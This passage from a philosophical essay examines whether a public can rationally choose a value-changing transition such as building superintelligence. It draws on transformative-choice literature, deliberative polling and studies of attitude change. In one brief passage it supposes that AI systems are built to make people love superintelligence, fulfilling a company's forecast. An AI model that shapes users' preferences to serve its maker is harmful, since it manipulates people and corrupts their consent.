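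Requiring the change to pass both the earlier and the later public's standards is safer, because a transition then couldn't be justified by lowering the later public's standard. The two standards would probably overlap somewhat, since both publics might condemn lying. But the requirement would also let the earlier public veto every improvement in the standard itself.

A third reply is that no standard has to stay fixed, as long as each change is legitimate by the standard in force at the time. Constitutions work this way. Article V of the US Constitution sets out how to amend the document, and Americans could use that procedure to amend most of Article V itself. But a series of acceptable steps can lead to a result that the people at the start would have found appalling. For example, if the public in each decade is content to hand another tenth of its decisions to machines, machines will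 be making all of them after a century.

The best reply appeals to standards that people have reason to accept whatever else they value. Someone who wants anything at all will usually do worse at getting it if others deceive her about what she is choosing, or if she can't notice and correct her mistakes. That gives nearly everyone grounds to object to fraud and hidden influence, before a transition or after it. There are exceptions, such as a monk who takes vows so that he can't reconsider. This standard is enough to condemn the cult and the drugged drink, but it helps much less where nobody lied and everyone could have stopped.

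### People who prefer a machine's judgement

Suppose that over twenty years people in a country hand more and more decisions to AI advisers, starting with tax returns and prescriptions, then schools and jobs, and finally whom to marry. The advisers never lie, and anyone can switch them off. People who follow the advice live longer, quarrel less and seldom regret anything. By the end, hardly anyone can still make a hard decision alone, but nearly everyone prefers the adviser's judgement to their own and is glad that the transition happened.

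Christman's test is to show a citizen the full history of her preference and see whether she feels alienated from it. If she finds nothing to object to, the preference seems to pass. But the test also requires that nothing has impaired her reflection, and this citizen hasn't reflected on anything difficult for years. She would probably like to ask her adviser what to make of the history, and then the adviser would be judging its own case. One could have asked her earlier, when she still reflected on difficult things, but she might well have approved of each small step then too.

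Khader's test gives a less comfortable result. The citizens are healthy, safe and prosperous, so their preference conflicts with flourishing only if making up one's own mind is part of flourishing. Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities, which is well known in development ethics, does include practical reason. But the preference must also have formed in bad conditions, and these conditions are in most respects the best that anyone has ever had. Someone applying the test would have to argue that they are bad for learning to make decisions, because nobody needs to make any. People could try out the last part of the test by having volunteers live without advisers for a few years, long enough to get their judgement back. If most of the volunteers then wanted to keep using their own judgement, that would count heavily against everyone else's preference.

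If they came home relieved, Christman would have little left to object to, since they had recovered the ability to reflect. Someone who thinks people should run their own lives might still object. She would have to hold that deciding for oneself is a good people can lose without missing it, and the people who have lost it don't agree.

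## The view that neither public's approval should decide

Anyone who objects to a healthy, contented country that lets machines decide for it needs a standard that the citizens' contentment can't change. Paul and Sunstein's welfarist criteria would be one such standard, and Khader's idea of basic flourishing would be another. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's more detailed list of capabilities sets out what all people should be able to do or be, whatever they have come to want.

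Nussbaum's 2000 book *Women and Human Development* describes women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, India, who were badly malnourished and had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme reached them. A state guided by their satisfaction would have had no reason to supply clean water. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities: a life of normal length, bodily health, bodily integrity, senses and imagination, emotional attachment, practical reason, fellowship with others, a relation to other species, play, and some control over political and material surroundings. She argues that the state should bring everyone up to a threshold in each, and that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortfall in another. People may choose whether to use a capability, so a woman with enough to eat may still fast.

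Nussbaum wrote the list with constitutions in mind, so it already applies to a state acting for others. It uses none of the four ratings in the numerical example. If machines make every political decision after the transition and people lose control over their surroundings, the transition fails, even though the later public rates it 80. If hunger and untreated disease keep many people below the threshold now, present life fails too, even though the earlier public rates it 60. But the list sets only a minimum and doesn't rank two lives that both clear every threshold, so it might not settle the choice for a rich, healthy country.

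Somebody also has to write the list, using the values people have at the time. An earlier public would take a life of normal length to be about eighty years, while a later public used to living for three hundred would regard death at eighty as a disaster. The economist Amartya Sen, who founded the capability approach, refused to fix a list because he thought people should settle its contents by public argument. Nussbaum treats hers as open to revision, but then it matters who may revise it. If the later public may remove practical reason from the list, people who let machines decide for them would meet its standard after all. If it may not, they would always be judged by the earlier public's values. One could let later publics add capabilities but never remove any, but a list from 1900 might well have included a husband's authority over his household, and later publics would have had to keep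 it. The objection is weakest against the most basic items, because hardly any public, before or after a transition, would want its children to go hungry.

Paul and the hosts discussed two simpler standards in *Do You Want To Become A Vampire?* (2021), a Center for Humane Technology podcast about technology that changes what its users want. The first, from James Carse, is to prefer whatever path allows the game to continue. Carse contrasted finite games, which people play to win and so to end, with infinite games, which they play to keep playing. The second, from Daniel Schmachtenberger, is to prefer the path that takes account of more "balance sheets", so that less harm falls on people who had no part in the choice.

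Carse's rule would forbid the transition that left only one more generation alive, which the weighted average approved. But a tyranny can also last a very long time, so people would have to agree on which game they wanted to continue. Either option in the numerical example may pass if the game is the survival of the species, but an irreversible transition fails if the game is the public's ability to change course. Schmachtenberger's rule depends on whose balance sheets are included. The earlier public loses 20 points if the transition goes ahead, and the later public, with its 80 points, has a balance sheet only in that case. A government that includes the later public has to weigh the two publics against each other, while one that excludes it lets the earlier public decide.

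### Choosing in order to find out

At the end of *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul concludes that people should choose by whether they want to discover who they will become, which doesn't require a standard that survives the change. A woman considering motherhood would ask whether she wants to find out what it is like instead of trying to guess. She can tell how much she cares about finding out, so she can decide on that basis. If she would rather not find out, she can decline without showing that a parent's life would be worse. Sunstein points to one reason discovery might matter. Recent psychological work on well-being considers happiness, a sense of purpose, and "psychological richness", which includes experiences that change people's values.

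The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections to choosing for the sake of discovery. The first is that a woman who has a child to find out who she will become seems to overlook the child. Paul could answer that this is a moral complaint, and that it applies equally to someone who has a child for her own happiness. The second is that discovery can't settle a choice between two transformative options, since each would reveal something. Callard adds that people who seek revelation for its own sake have no way to value one revelation above another. In *Transformative Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2015) finds it odd to treat having a child as a decision about acquiring knowledge, when it is a decision about whether to bring someone into the world. In her view, Paul has replaced a hard question with an easier, related one.

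A state would find these objections harder to answer. In her Edge talk, Paul says it is fine to try durian for the sake of discovery because so little is at stake, and she leaves moral questions aside. A trustee may gamble her own savings out of curiosity, but she may gamble the trust fund that way only if the beneficiaries tell her to. A government that gambled on discovery would likewise need instructions from people who knew it was a gamble. It would also have to protect the losers from ruin and leave room for anyone who did not want to make the discovery.

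The Apollo programme came fairly close to meeting these conditions, since the astronauts volunteered and most taxpayers risked only money. Building superintelligence would not easily meet any of them. People not yet born can't instruct anyone, and a government would owe them a better reason for building it than their ancestors' curiosity.

On Paul's proposal, the four ratings in the numerical example no longer matter. The earlier public goes ahead if it is curious and declines if it isn't, whether or not the later public would hate the result. Alternatively, the earlier public could add discovery to the other things it values, but it would then have to value discovery at more than 20 points to go ahead.

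### Choosing without grounds

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubts that people can make their biggest decisions rationally in the usual sense. A person "opts" when she makes a choice that she knows is irrevocable and will transform her core beliefs and desires. Afterwards she remains aware of the life she rejected and may compare her own with it. Ullmann-Margalit's examples include Edward VIII's abdication and the pioneers who went to Palestine in the 1920s to become a new kind of Jew.

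Opting changes a person's desires and how she takes in evidence, so she will later judge her actions from what Ullmann-Margalit calls a new "rationality base", but she has only the old one when she decides. Ullmann-Margalit doesn't conclude that people who opt are irrational, since there may be no rational way to opt. She returns to the subject in *Big Decisions* (2006), describing a man who feared that having a child would make him as boring as his friends. He had a child, became boring and was happy. She responds to the question of whether he chose rightly by asking, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

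Each row of the numerical example yields a verdict in the same way, and there is no third row for choosing between them. A person in that position may have to pick a life without sufficient grounds. But Ullmann-Margalit expressly leaves out decisions that officials take for others, such as a statesman's decision to go to war or a judge's decision to pass a death sentence. One reason to leave them out is that officials owe the people they affect grounds for their decisions. A judge who admitted that she had passed a death sentence without grounds would have shown that she should not have passed it.

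Her practical advice applies to governments more easily. She suggests breaking a big decision into small, reversible steps, as when a couple live together before marrying or an academic teaches abroad for a term before accepting a permanent post there. A government could run trials too, but a trial may itself change people's values. Suppose their ratings of the two lives move steadily during the transition from 60 and 40 to 20 and 80. A quarter of the way through, they will rate both lives at 50, and from then on they will prefer to finish. A national trial that went that far would leave a public with no wish to stop, even if it could still undo every step. A trial in one town would leave most people's values unchanged.

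Ullmann-Margalit also describes how people avoid opting. Some drift, taking small steps and seeing only in retrospect that those steps decided the course of their lives. Others, she speculates, subtly arrange for one option to seem inevitable so they no longer have to choose. Executives who insist that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does may be doing this, although they may also be right that their competitors would build it anyway.

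### Committing to one of the options

Chang thinks the problem Paul and Ullmann-Margalit raise is smaller than they suppose. If an event after the choice will change what a person wants, they can treat that as one more fact and choose by their present preferences. A man who learns that he would probably adore fatherhood may or may not start to want it more, but either way he has preferences to act on. He could also follow what a fully informed, ideal version of himself would prefer, or he could wait and proceed gradually. Until somebody shows that such methods fail, Chang sees no special difficulty for theories of rational choice.

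Under the first method, the earlier public learns about the later public's rating of 80, takes it into account and does whatever it then prefers. If it still rates the two lives at 60 and 40, it declines. Elected governments could follow this method, but it gives the decision back to the earlier public. The second method would require someone to say what an ideally informed public would want, and supporters and opponents of superintelligence would probably describe very different ideals.

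Chang finds a real challenge in choices where the act of choosing changes the person. Two options may be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good. She tests for this by slightly improving one option. If having a child and remaining childless were exactly equal, the offer of a part-time nanny would decide the matter, but for many people it wouldn't. A woman whose reasons don't settle the choice can commit herself to, say, the bond between parent and child. Her commitment gives her a new reason and makes her someone who has most reason to become a parent. If she doesn't commit, she can still drift into an option or pick one arbitrarily. But commitment can't override the reasons she already has. If having a child would make her suicidal, no commitment can make it the right choice.

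States make commitments too. The six countries that signed the Treaty of Rome in 1957 declared their determination to lay the foundations of an ever closer union among Europe's peoples, and their governments arguably gained new reasons for action. On Chang's account, however, the new reason comes from the will of the person who commits, and a citizen who opposed the treaty made no such commitment. Her objection is also one of the reasons that must leave the matter undecided before anyone else's commitment can settle it.

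In the numerical example, the earlier public's reasons still favor one future, because it prefers 60 to 40. They might no longer favor either if it came to care about the later public's lives as much as its own and found the two futures on a par. A majority could then reasonably commit to one of them, unless the risk of disaster or the claims of dissenters had already ruled it out.

### The case for abstaining

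None of these accounts clearly entitles a government to go ahead, and one could conclude that it shouldn't. Anyone who irreversibly changes a whole public's values needs the authority to do so, and neither public can clearly give it. People also disagree about how to weigh the two publics and which changes of value are legitimate. Discovery and commitment may entitle a person to change herself, but not her neighbours. A surgeon without valid consent doesn't operate on a conscious patient, who can usually have the operation later if he changes his mind.

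The philosopher Jennifer Lackey makes a related point about prison, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Prisoners can change profoundly, and a life sentence without parole prevents anyone from acting on later evidence that they have changed. An irreversible transition would likewise prevent a whole public from acting on what it later learned.

But abstaining also shapes people's values. In the 1630s Japan's shoguns forbade their subjects to leave the country, and they soon confined European trade to a single Dutch post at Nagasaki. By the time American warships arrived in 1853 to demand that the country open up, generations had grown up under the policy, and some of its defenders presumably valued seclusion because they had known nothing else. Children raised under a ban on superintelligence might likewise learn to rate life without it at 60, and their approval would be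 no better evidence than the later public's 80. They would also get used to the inspectors and limits on computer chips that a ban would probably require. Japan's experience also shows that a country can abstain only as long as more powerful countries let it.

Abstaining also denies people benefits, and they may not have agreed to lose them. About 60 million people die every year, and superintelligence might save many of them. The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi argues that people have a moral duty not to interfere when others choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. Someone who longs to live with superintelligence could appeal to that duty to oppose a ban. Opponents of a ban can add that if such choices were forbidden because no one had the authority to make them, the printing press would have been forbidden too.

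A defender of abstaining can reply that Akhlaghi's duty protects people who remake themselves, whereas building superintelligence would remake everyone else too. She can also limit her argument to irreversible changes that nobody can escape, which probably excludes most inventions, though printing looks like a borderline case. The benefits of superintelligence are harder to dismiss, but they are a weaker objection to delay than to permanent refusal. Even if superintelligence would have prevented every death in a given year, with about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. Both publics presumably want to survive, so this calculation doesn't depend on whose values count. Because it rests only on survival, it gives no reason to refuse a transition that is already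 safe.

In the original numerical example, the advice to abstain matches the earlier public's refusal. The unhappy-either-way case is a harder test, because a public that abstains goes without something it wants. It would have regretted going ahead, but a defender of abstaining can't cite that regret without letting the later public's judgment count after all.

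## Whether a public can know enough before it chooses

The earlier public can only guess what life with the transition would be like. Its consent or refusal can be informed if it can guess well enough, but otherwise its consent means little.

A deaf woman considering a cochlear implant, which could give her some hearing, may not know how often the operation works, what hearing is like, or whether she will come to care less about the signing friends she grew up with. Her surgeon can tell her the success rate. People with implants can describe sound, though this may mean little to her if she has never heard anything. They can also tell her how their loyalties changed, but she may find it hard to imagine not minding the same change in herself. A public deciding about superintelligence may likewise not know the facts, what life will be like, or what it will come to value, and information won't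 help equally with all three.

### Foreseeing an unfamiliar experience

Paul's claim that some experiences are unforeseeable draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. In it, Mary is a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the physics of colour and has read what other people write about red, but she still learns something when she first sees a red object. Paul thinks first-time parents learn what parenthood is like in the same way.

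Several philosophers think people can know something of what parenthood is like before they have children. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the debate, Harman argues that someone who has looked after a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, has at least some evidence of what it is like. Meena Krishnamurthy makes a similar point about babysitting and raising a cat. Nathaniel Sharadin starts from facts about parenthood, such as the sleep and money parents lose. Many graduate students already know how it feels to be tired and poor, so they can form a rough idea of a parent's life. People seem to reason this way about small things too. Someone who has eaten green and red grapes can sensibly guess how a yellow one tastes.

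Paul replies that if Harman did know enough beforehand, becoming a parent was not transformative for her, because the relevant change had happened earlier. The same event can be transformative for one person and not for another. This reply defends Paul's claim by making it true by definition, and it doesn't settle how many prospective parents are in Mary's position. Paul's claim is most convincing for people who gain or lose a sense, since nothing in a deaf woman's past resembles hearing as closely as babysitting resembles parenthood.

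Other critics attribute people's ignorance of unfamiliar experiences to limits of imagination. Amy Kind thinks that such experiences differ only in how hard they are to imagine, so a person with a good imagination could start from an evening's babysitting and gradually work up to imagining parenthood, perhaps with help from novels and films. Nomy Arpaly thinks that people often fail to imagine even simple things. For example, most of us have never considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, it would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. People also overrate their ability to imagine things, and so ignore those who know better, as when a family doesn't believe a depressed relative's account of how she feels. If Arpaly is right, people could remedy much of their ignorance by listening to those who have had the experience.

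Members of the earlier public already know parts of what life with superintelligence might involve. People with inherited wealth know how it feels not to need a job, and everyone has been a child who depended on adults who understood far more. But while a babysitter knows which parts of her evening resemble parenthood because parents have told her, nobody can yet say whether superintelligence would bring general wealth, childlike dependence, both or neither. Sharadin's method also works for parenthood only because everyone agrees on facts such as that babies wake at night. The corresponding facts about superintelligence are disputed, so a public trying to imagine life with it would first have to decide which of several very different lives to imagine. It would also face Arpaly's problem, since some of the details that mattered most might not have occurred to anyone.

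### Choosing by other people's reports

A person may not need to know what an experience is like if she knows how good it is. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside is pleased, though nobody can describe what they saw, and it seems rational to look. Knowing that the alternative is terrible can also be enough. McKinnon argues that this makes gender transition a rational choice for many people who suffer severely without it. A country dying of plague could make the same argument for choosing an unknown future, but a public that rates its present life at 60 would find that argument harder to make.

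The results are usually more mixed than in the mystery box. Pettigrew (2017), in *Transformative experience and the knowledge norms for action*, deals with this by treating a person's ignorance of her own values as one more thing to assign probabilities to. He imagines deciding whether to adopt a child. Parents tell him that 10 per cent of them value the experience at 10, 60 per cent at 3 and 30 per cent at −12. If he has no other evidence and is sure that the adoption agency will accept him, the expected value of adopting is:

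0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × (−12) = −0.8

If he values staying childless at 0, he should not adopt. He reaches this answer without knowing what parenthood is like.

Paul accepts the arithmetic but objects to where the probabilities come from. She thinks that someone who lets other people's ratings settle such a personal matter is no longer making her own decision, and she warns of "a future determined by Big Data or Big Morality". This worry is reasonable when the choice is whether to have a child, but weaker when it concerns public policy. We would think a health minister negligent if she ignored the trial results and approved a vaccine by imagining how it would feel. Voters are somewhere in between, because they are choosing for themselves and for their neighbours. A public therefore has less reason than a prospective parent to object to using statistics, where they exist.

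Sarah Moss defends Paul differently, by questioning whether the statistics apply to the person choosing. In her example, half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who means to decline one can't give herself a 50 per cent chance of a miraculous birth, and neither can a woman who hasn't decided. If a fifth of the women decline epidurals, the figure for the rest must be 60 per cent, so the undecided woman's chance is either 10 or 60 per cent, depending on what she does. Moss concludes that a person knows a probability only if she can rule out belonging to an exceptional group. Parents may differ in ways that nobody has identified, and someone without children may have no idea which parents she resembles.

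Moss combines this defence with the principle that people should act only on what they know. Pettigrew argues that the result abandons much of what was distinctive in Paul's challenge and also fails on its own terms. People often have to act on probabilities that fall short of knowledge, as when they take an umbrella because it might rain. But Moss's example is still a good reason to ask whom a statistic describes before relying on it.

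### Countries that started alike

The blog post *Can We Make Rational Decisions to Transition to Justice?* applies the dispute to a country moving from autocracy to democracy. Its citizens have never lived in a democracy, so on Paul's view they can't know whether they will value it. The post suggests that they could start from smaller experiences of the same type, such as decisions that families, neighbours or community groups make together. They might also have reasons to choose democracy that don't depend on what living in one is like. If democracy protects human rights, for example, they may owe it to one another whether or not they will enjoy it.

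The citizens could also look at countries that have already made the change. Suppose some of those countries were glad of it and others weren't. This is Moss's problem again, because the citizens don't know which group their own country will join. The post replies that they know something about their starting point, so they can look at how the change went in countries that once had a similar economy, culture and society. This won't tell them exactly what democracy will be like for them, but it may give them an approximate idea, which the post suggests may be enough for a rational choice.

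Spaniards had plenty of such evidence when Franco died in 1975. Portugal and Greece had got rid of their dictatorships the year before. Many Spaniards had worked in France or West Germany, and older people could remember the Spanish republic of the 1930s, which had ended in civil war. The evidence was mixed, and Spain differed from each of those countries, but a Spanish voter was in a much better position than Mary in her room.

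No society has yet lived with superintelligence, so the earlier public has no example like Portugal's to study. The first country to try anything is in this position, as the first modern democracies were. Superintelligence may be unusual because its effects might spread across the world within a few years, leaving no country able to stay out and learn from those that went first.

People fill the gap with analogies. An optimist may recall that people once feared railways and electricity but came to like them. A pessimist may recall peoples who were conquered by strangers with much better weapons. Moss's question about exceptional groups applies to both analogies. Railways and electricity left human beings as the most capable agents around, so the optimist can't rule out that superintelligence belongs in a different group. The pessimist's conquerors had human motives, and the people they met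 had not designed them. Such analogies can suggest what to hope for or worry about, but they don't provide anything like the figures Pettigrew had from parents.

### What life with today's AI can teach

Living with present AI may be the closest the public can come to trying out life with superintelligence, much as babysitting gives people a partial experience of parenthood. A tenant who asks a chatbot about a dispute with her landlord learns a little about depending on a machine for legal knowledge she lacks. Someone who comes to prefer a chatbot's letters to his own learns how it feels when a machine does better at something he was proud of. But people still largely run the governments, companies and courts these users deal with, and the users can usually find a person to ask for a second opinion. They know what it is like to use a powerful tool in a world that people run, and superintelligence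 might end human control of that world.

Paul's reply to Harman also raises a problem here. The more people learn about the transition by living with AI, the more of it they may already have been through. By the time a public knew enough to give informed consent, it might no longer have the values it had when it wanted to be asked.

Experiments might teach people something about a change before a whole society goes through it. *The science fiction science method* (Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon, 2025) proposes simulating future technologies and measuring how volunteers behave with them. The aim is to get around the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its effects, and hard to steer once they are clear. In the researchers' own work on driverless cars, for example, people said that as citizens they wanted cars to save as many lives as possible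 in an unavoidable crash, but as buyers they preferred cars that protected the passengers. A later online experiment collected more than 40 million decisions about such crashes from around the world. The researchers did all this work before anyone could buy a fully driverless car.

The simulations vary widely in realism. Some researchers only ask people to read a short description. Others use virtual reality or have a hidden person play the part of a machine. In one study, for example, volunteers took orders from a robot boss that an experimenter controlled. In more expensive simulations, crews live in habitats built to imitate a base on Mars.

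Rahwan and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may misjudge how they would feel, that the real technology may turn out differently, and that society may have changed by the time it arrives. Twenty years ago, for instance, pollsters asked the public about using nanotechnology to enhance people's mental abilities, and the field then developed in other directions. More realistic simulations help mainly with the first problem. To limit the other two, they recommend studying the near-term effects of technologies that already exist at least as small prototypes and that would change society only moderately. They consider the end of ageing, for example, too disruptive to study well. They don't want researchers to avoid AI, but they advise testing narrower uses, such as medical triage, rather than its most civilisation-changing possibilities. Superintelligence as a whole therefore falls outside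 the range where they expect the method to work best.

A deeper problem is that technologies change values in ways an experiment may miss. Rahwan and colleagues point out that the contraceptive pill changed norms about premarital sex and women's work. If researchers in 1955 had asked women to spend an afternoon imagining such a pill, they would have learned how women with the values of 1955 reacted to it, but much less about what those women's daughters would think in 1975, after growing up with it. An afternoon with a simulated superintelligence would likewise show how people react to it before living with one has changed their values.

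Longer experiments might do better. Crockett notes that researchers can seldom produce transformative experiences on demand, except in studies of psychedelic drugs. Volunteers who spent a year in something like the Mars habitats, with an AI adviser managing their affairs, might change their values enough for researchers to notice. But they would have chosen to go, and they would come home to a society that hadn't changed. It would also be hard to make the adviser realistic, because a person playing it from behind a screen could pass for a clever robot but not for something far cleverer than every human being.

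### Asking an AI what the change will be like

People already ask AI systems about their careers and marriages, so they may well ask them about transformative societal choices. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, argues that AI can't make transformative choices rational, even if it is unbiased and draws correct conclusions from its data, because the data it would need doesn't exist.

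Bioethicists have proposed a tool that would read the emails and social media posts of a patient who can't speak for herself and predict which treatment she would want. A similar tool might tell a woman whether she would value motherhood, partly by counting how many baby videos she watches. To base a prediction on that number, the tool would need a generalisation drawn from other people, such as that those who watch more baby videos get more out of being parents. Her own past choices would show what she values now but not how she would value motherhood, because she has never been a mother.

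An AI could also let her chat with a digital copy of herself that simulates having had a child. Villiger doubts that this would make her future self less alien to her, since the copy has never been a parent. Talking to a real mother who used to be much like her should work at least as well. Even if the AI could accurately predict both her experience and her later values, those predictions wouldn't settle how much weight her later values deserve, which is a moral question.

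His demand that the values be the chooser's own matters less for a public, for the same reason that Paul's worry about statistics does. The lack of data matters more, because a mother-to-be can draw on the experience of millions of parents, but no society has tried superintelligence, so an AI asked how people will like it has no record to draw on.

Villiger does think AI can improve people's beliefs about how likely outcomes are and point out possibilities they had missed. That would help with Arpaly's giraffe, and it might help a public find dangers or benefits no one had considered. But a system can also make its own predictions come true. Villiger cites Sharadin's point that a recommendation algorithm can become more accurate by changing what people like to match its predictions. A company could forecast that the public will love superintelligence, then build systems that lead people to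 love it. The forecast would be correct, but it should not count as independent evidence.

### What happens when people learn more

Most surveys give people little chance to think about an issue before asking their opinion. In a Deliberative Poll, organisers survey a sample of the public, then give them balanced briefing materials and let them discuss the issue in small groups and question experts. They then repeat the survey. A control group answers the same questions without deliberating, which helps to separate the effects of deliberation from those of news over the same period.

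The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll of this kind in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States, another 52 from Colorado, and control groups. It concerned proposals in Colorado's law on AI and consumers, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. It did not cover generative AI, such as chatbots, or superintelligence. The samples were small enough that, even with perfectly random sampling, the margin of error for a result near 50 per cent would be about 7 points for the national group and 14 for Colorado.

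Decision-making algorithms are a good subject for deliberation because much of what participants need to know is already known. Companies use these systems now, so an expert can explain how often they make mistakes, and a participant may have encountered one when applying for a job. A Deliberative Poll on superintelligence would have to rely on briefing materials full of forecasts, most of which experts would disagree about. It could still be useful, because the 2025 poll on superhuman AI gave only a short description and can't show how people would have answered after a fuller account. Suppose support for a prohibition fell by 15 points among people who deliberated and by 2 points in the control group. That would be good evidence that many of the original answers had depended on things people hadn't known or hadn't thought through. If support didn't change, it would be much harder to dismiss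 as ignorance.

The numerical example shows how much such learning could be worth. Suppose the earlier public rates life with the transition at 40 because it thinks two outcomes are equally likely, one it would rate at 70 and one at 10. If it has to decide now, it keeps its present life, which it rates at 60. If it could first find out which outcome it would get, it would go ahead in the good case and decline in the bad one, for an average of 65. Research that shows whether developers can keep superintelligence under control provides this kind of information. It improves the public's decision by the values the public already has, so people can fund it without first settling whose values count.

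Information about what the new life is like helps less, because some of that experience may be impossible to convey in words. The public can still learn from familiar experiences that resemble parts of that life, and it can ask people who use AI heavily. If the disputed facts became clearer, the public would also know better which familiar experiences to draw on.

Future values are harder still to predict, partly because they will depend on decisions that companies and governments haven't yet made about what to build and what to allow. Psychologists have also found that people expect to change for the better, which may lead a public to overlook changes it would dislike. And knowing that a change is coming is different from seeing things as the changed person will. Paul distinguishes between imagining oneself as one is now, but with a child, and taking the point of view of the parent one would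 become, and most people can do only the first.

Someone who could foresee the change perfectly might still not welcome it. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist who will one day inherit a fortune and suspects that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He tells his wife that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. He objects to the change itself, so a better forecast wouldn't help him. If his older self assured him that rich landowners are happy with their opinions, he would presumably take that as confirming his fear.

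## Whether approval rises because values have changed

Suppose Parfit's young Russian inherits his fortune, and at fifty he tells his wife that he is glad he kept it. He may have learned that the school he now runs with the money helps his poorer neighbours more than handing it out would. He may have found that the law wouldn't let him give the fortune away, and accepted that. Or he may have stopped caring about the poor. His wife would think very differently of him in each case, although he sounds equally glad in all three.

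A public can come to approve of a transition in the same ways, through learning, resignation or changed values. Approval can also rise through replacement, as people who objected die and younger people who never objected grow up. Only learning makes it fairly clear that the earlier public would have approved too if it had known the same facts. In the numerical example, learning would mean that the earlier public's rating of 40 for life with the transition was a bad guess.

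### What each explanation predicts

To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to go back to the same people and ask them about more than their approval.

| Explanation | People who lived through the change | Their beliefs about its effects | Their values on unrelated matters | If going back became easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Approve more as they find things out | Change first, and are true | Stay the same | Approval lasts |
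| Resignation | Approve more once the change is certain | Change little, or only afterwards | Stay the same | Approval falls |
| Changed values | Approve more, usually slowly | Need not change | Change too | Approval lasts |
| Replacement | Approve no more than before | Need not change | Stay the same | Depends on why the young approve |

Suppose approval of superintelligence rises after it has cured several cancers. If people approve because of the cures, they should have become more hopeful about medicine before they became more approving, and those who haven't heard of the cures should approve no more than before. If their values have changed, their answers to other questions should change too, such as whether they would rather make their own mistakes or take good advice. They should even choose differently between two lives described in the same words as twenty years earlier.

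Real cases will usually be mixtures. People who are stuck with something may persuade themselves that it works well, so their beliefs and approval rise together, and researchers have to find out which changed first. Skilful propaganda could also look like learning because it changes beliefs before approval, so researchers would also have to check whether the beliefs are true.

Replacement is easy to mistake for people changing their minds. Suppose 40 per cent of a public approves of a transition when it begins, and 60 per cent approves twenty years later. Over that time, a quarter of the original public has died and as many young people have grown up. If 20 per cent of those who died had approved, and 80 per cent of the young people do, replacement accounts for 15 of the 20 points. Among those who lived through the whole period, approval has risen only from about 47 to about 53 per cent.

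Replacement also doesn't explain why the young people approve. They may know more than their grandparents did, or the transition may have given them different values from the start.

### Approval after bans and tolls

The psychologist Kristin Laurin studied resignation almost in isolation by choosing a period too short for much else to happen. Her paper *Inaugurating Rationalization* (2018) contains three field studies of changes that people knew were coming, each comparing attitudes in the days just before the change took effect with attitudes in the days just after. San Franciscans became less opposed to a ban on plastic water bottles. Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably once he was in office. After Ontario banned smoking in places such as restaurant patios, smokers remembered having smoked less in those places than they had reported before the ban.

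Replacement can't explain shifts within a few days, and core values seldom change that fast. People also can't have learned much in a day about how the ban works. The main change was that the ban had taken effect, and Laurin argues that this prompts people to look for its good side. Her studies are good evidence that approval can rise without anyone having found a reason for it. They don't show how much of the approval that pollsters measure ten years after a change arises in the same way.

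In January 2006 Stockholm began a seven-month trial of charging drivers who crossed the boundary of the inner city, which gave residents time to learn about the charge's effects. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth and queues shortened. Just over a third of residents had supported the charge shortly before the trial. In a referendum that September, 53 per cent of those who voted yes or no wanted to keep it, and by 2011 about 70 per cent supported it in surveys.

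The city had switched the charge off at the end of July and didn't bring it back until August 2007, so people voted while driving into the centre was free. If they simply accepted whatever existed, they should have voted no. Real politics rarely comes closer to Elster's test, and the result favours learning as the explanation. But the people who had learned about shorter queues didn't all agree. Most of the neighbouring municipalities that held their own votes rejected the charge, and many of their residents would have had to pay it to get to work.

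Gothenburg's congestion charge, which began in 2013, makes the Stockholm result harder to interpret. Maria Börjesson, Jonas Eliasson and Carl Hamilton surveyed residents before and after it started, and reported in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing* (2016) that support rose there too. They concluded that the main cause was status quo bias, after ruling out other explanations. The benefits had not turned out larger than people expected or the drawbacks smaller, and changes in people's views on the environment, fairness or taxation couldn't explain the rise. Their conclusion could be wrong if they overlooked another explanation. Even with the extra support, a majority voted against the charge in 2014.

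Eliasson, who also helped to design Stockholm's charge, has said that many residents who came to support it believed they had liked it all along. This and the evidence from the Ontario smokers are good reasons not to rely on people's memories of their earlier views. If nobody records the public's views before a transition, it may be impossible to recover them later.

A driver who learns to like a toll cares about much the same things as before, so none of these changes was a transition. But they show that support can almost double without any sign that people's values have changed. A large rise in approval of superintelligence would therefore not by itself show that superintelligence had changed people's values.

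### When approval doesn't follow

Approval sometimes falls instead. In June 2016, 52 per cent of British voters chose to leave the European Union, and the polling company YouGov has since asked many times whether the decision was right. Soon after the referendum, slightly more people said it was right than wrong. In January 2025, five years after Britain left, 30 per cent said it was right and 55 per cent said it was wrong.

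Part of the reason is that younger voters have replaced older ones. Among people aged 18 to 24, who had been too young to vote in 2016, 75 per cent said that leaving had been the wrong choice and 10 per cent the right one. But about 18 per cent of Leave voters also thought the vote had been wrong. They had probably learned something, or believed they had, since 62 per cent of the public thought that Brexit had so far been more of a failure than a success. All of this could have happened without a change in anyone's core values. A Leave voter who wanted a richer country with lower immigration could still want both and be disappointed.

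So if resignation raised approval of Brexit at all, other things outweighed it. A 2012 experiment by Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons suggests one reason. They told people that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Compared with a control group, those who read that the new limits would definitely come viewed them more favourably, while those who read that the limits would probably come viewed them less favourably. Britain could apply to rejoin the European Union, and politicians kept arguing about it, so people who disliked Brexit had little reason to accept it.

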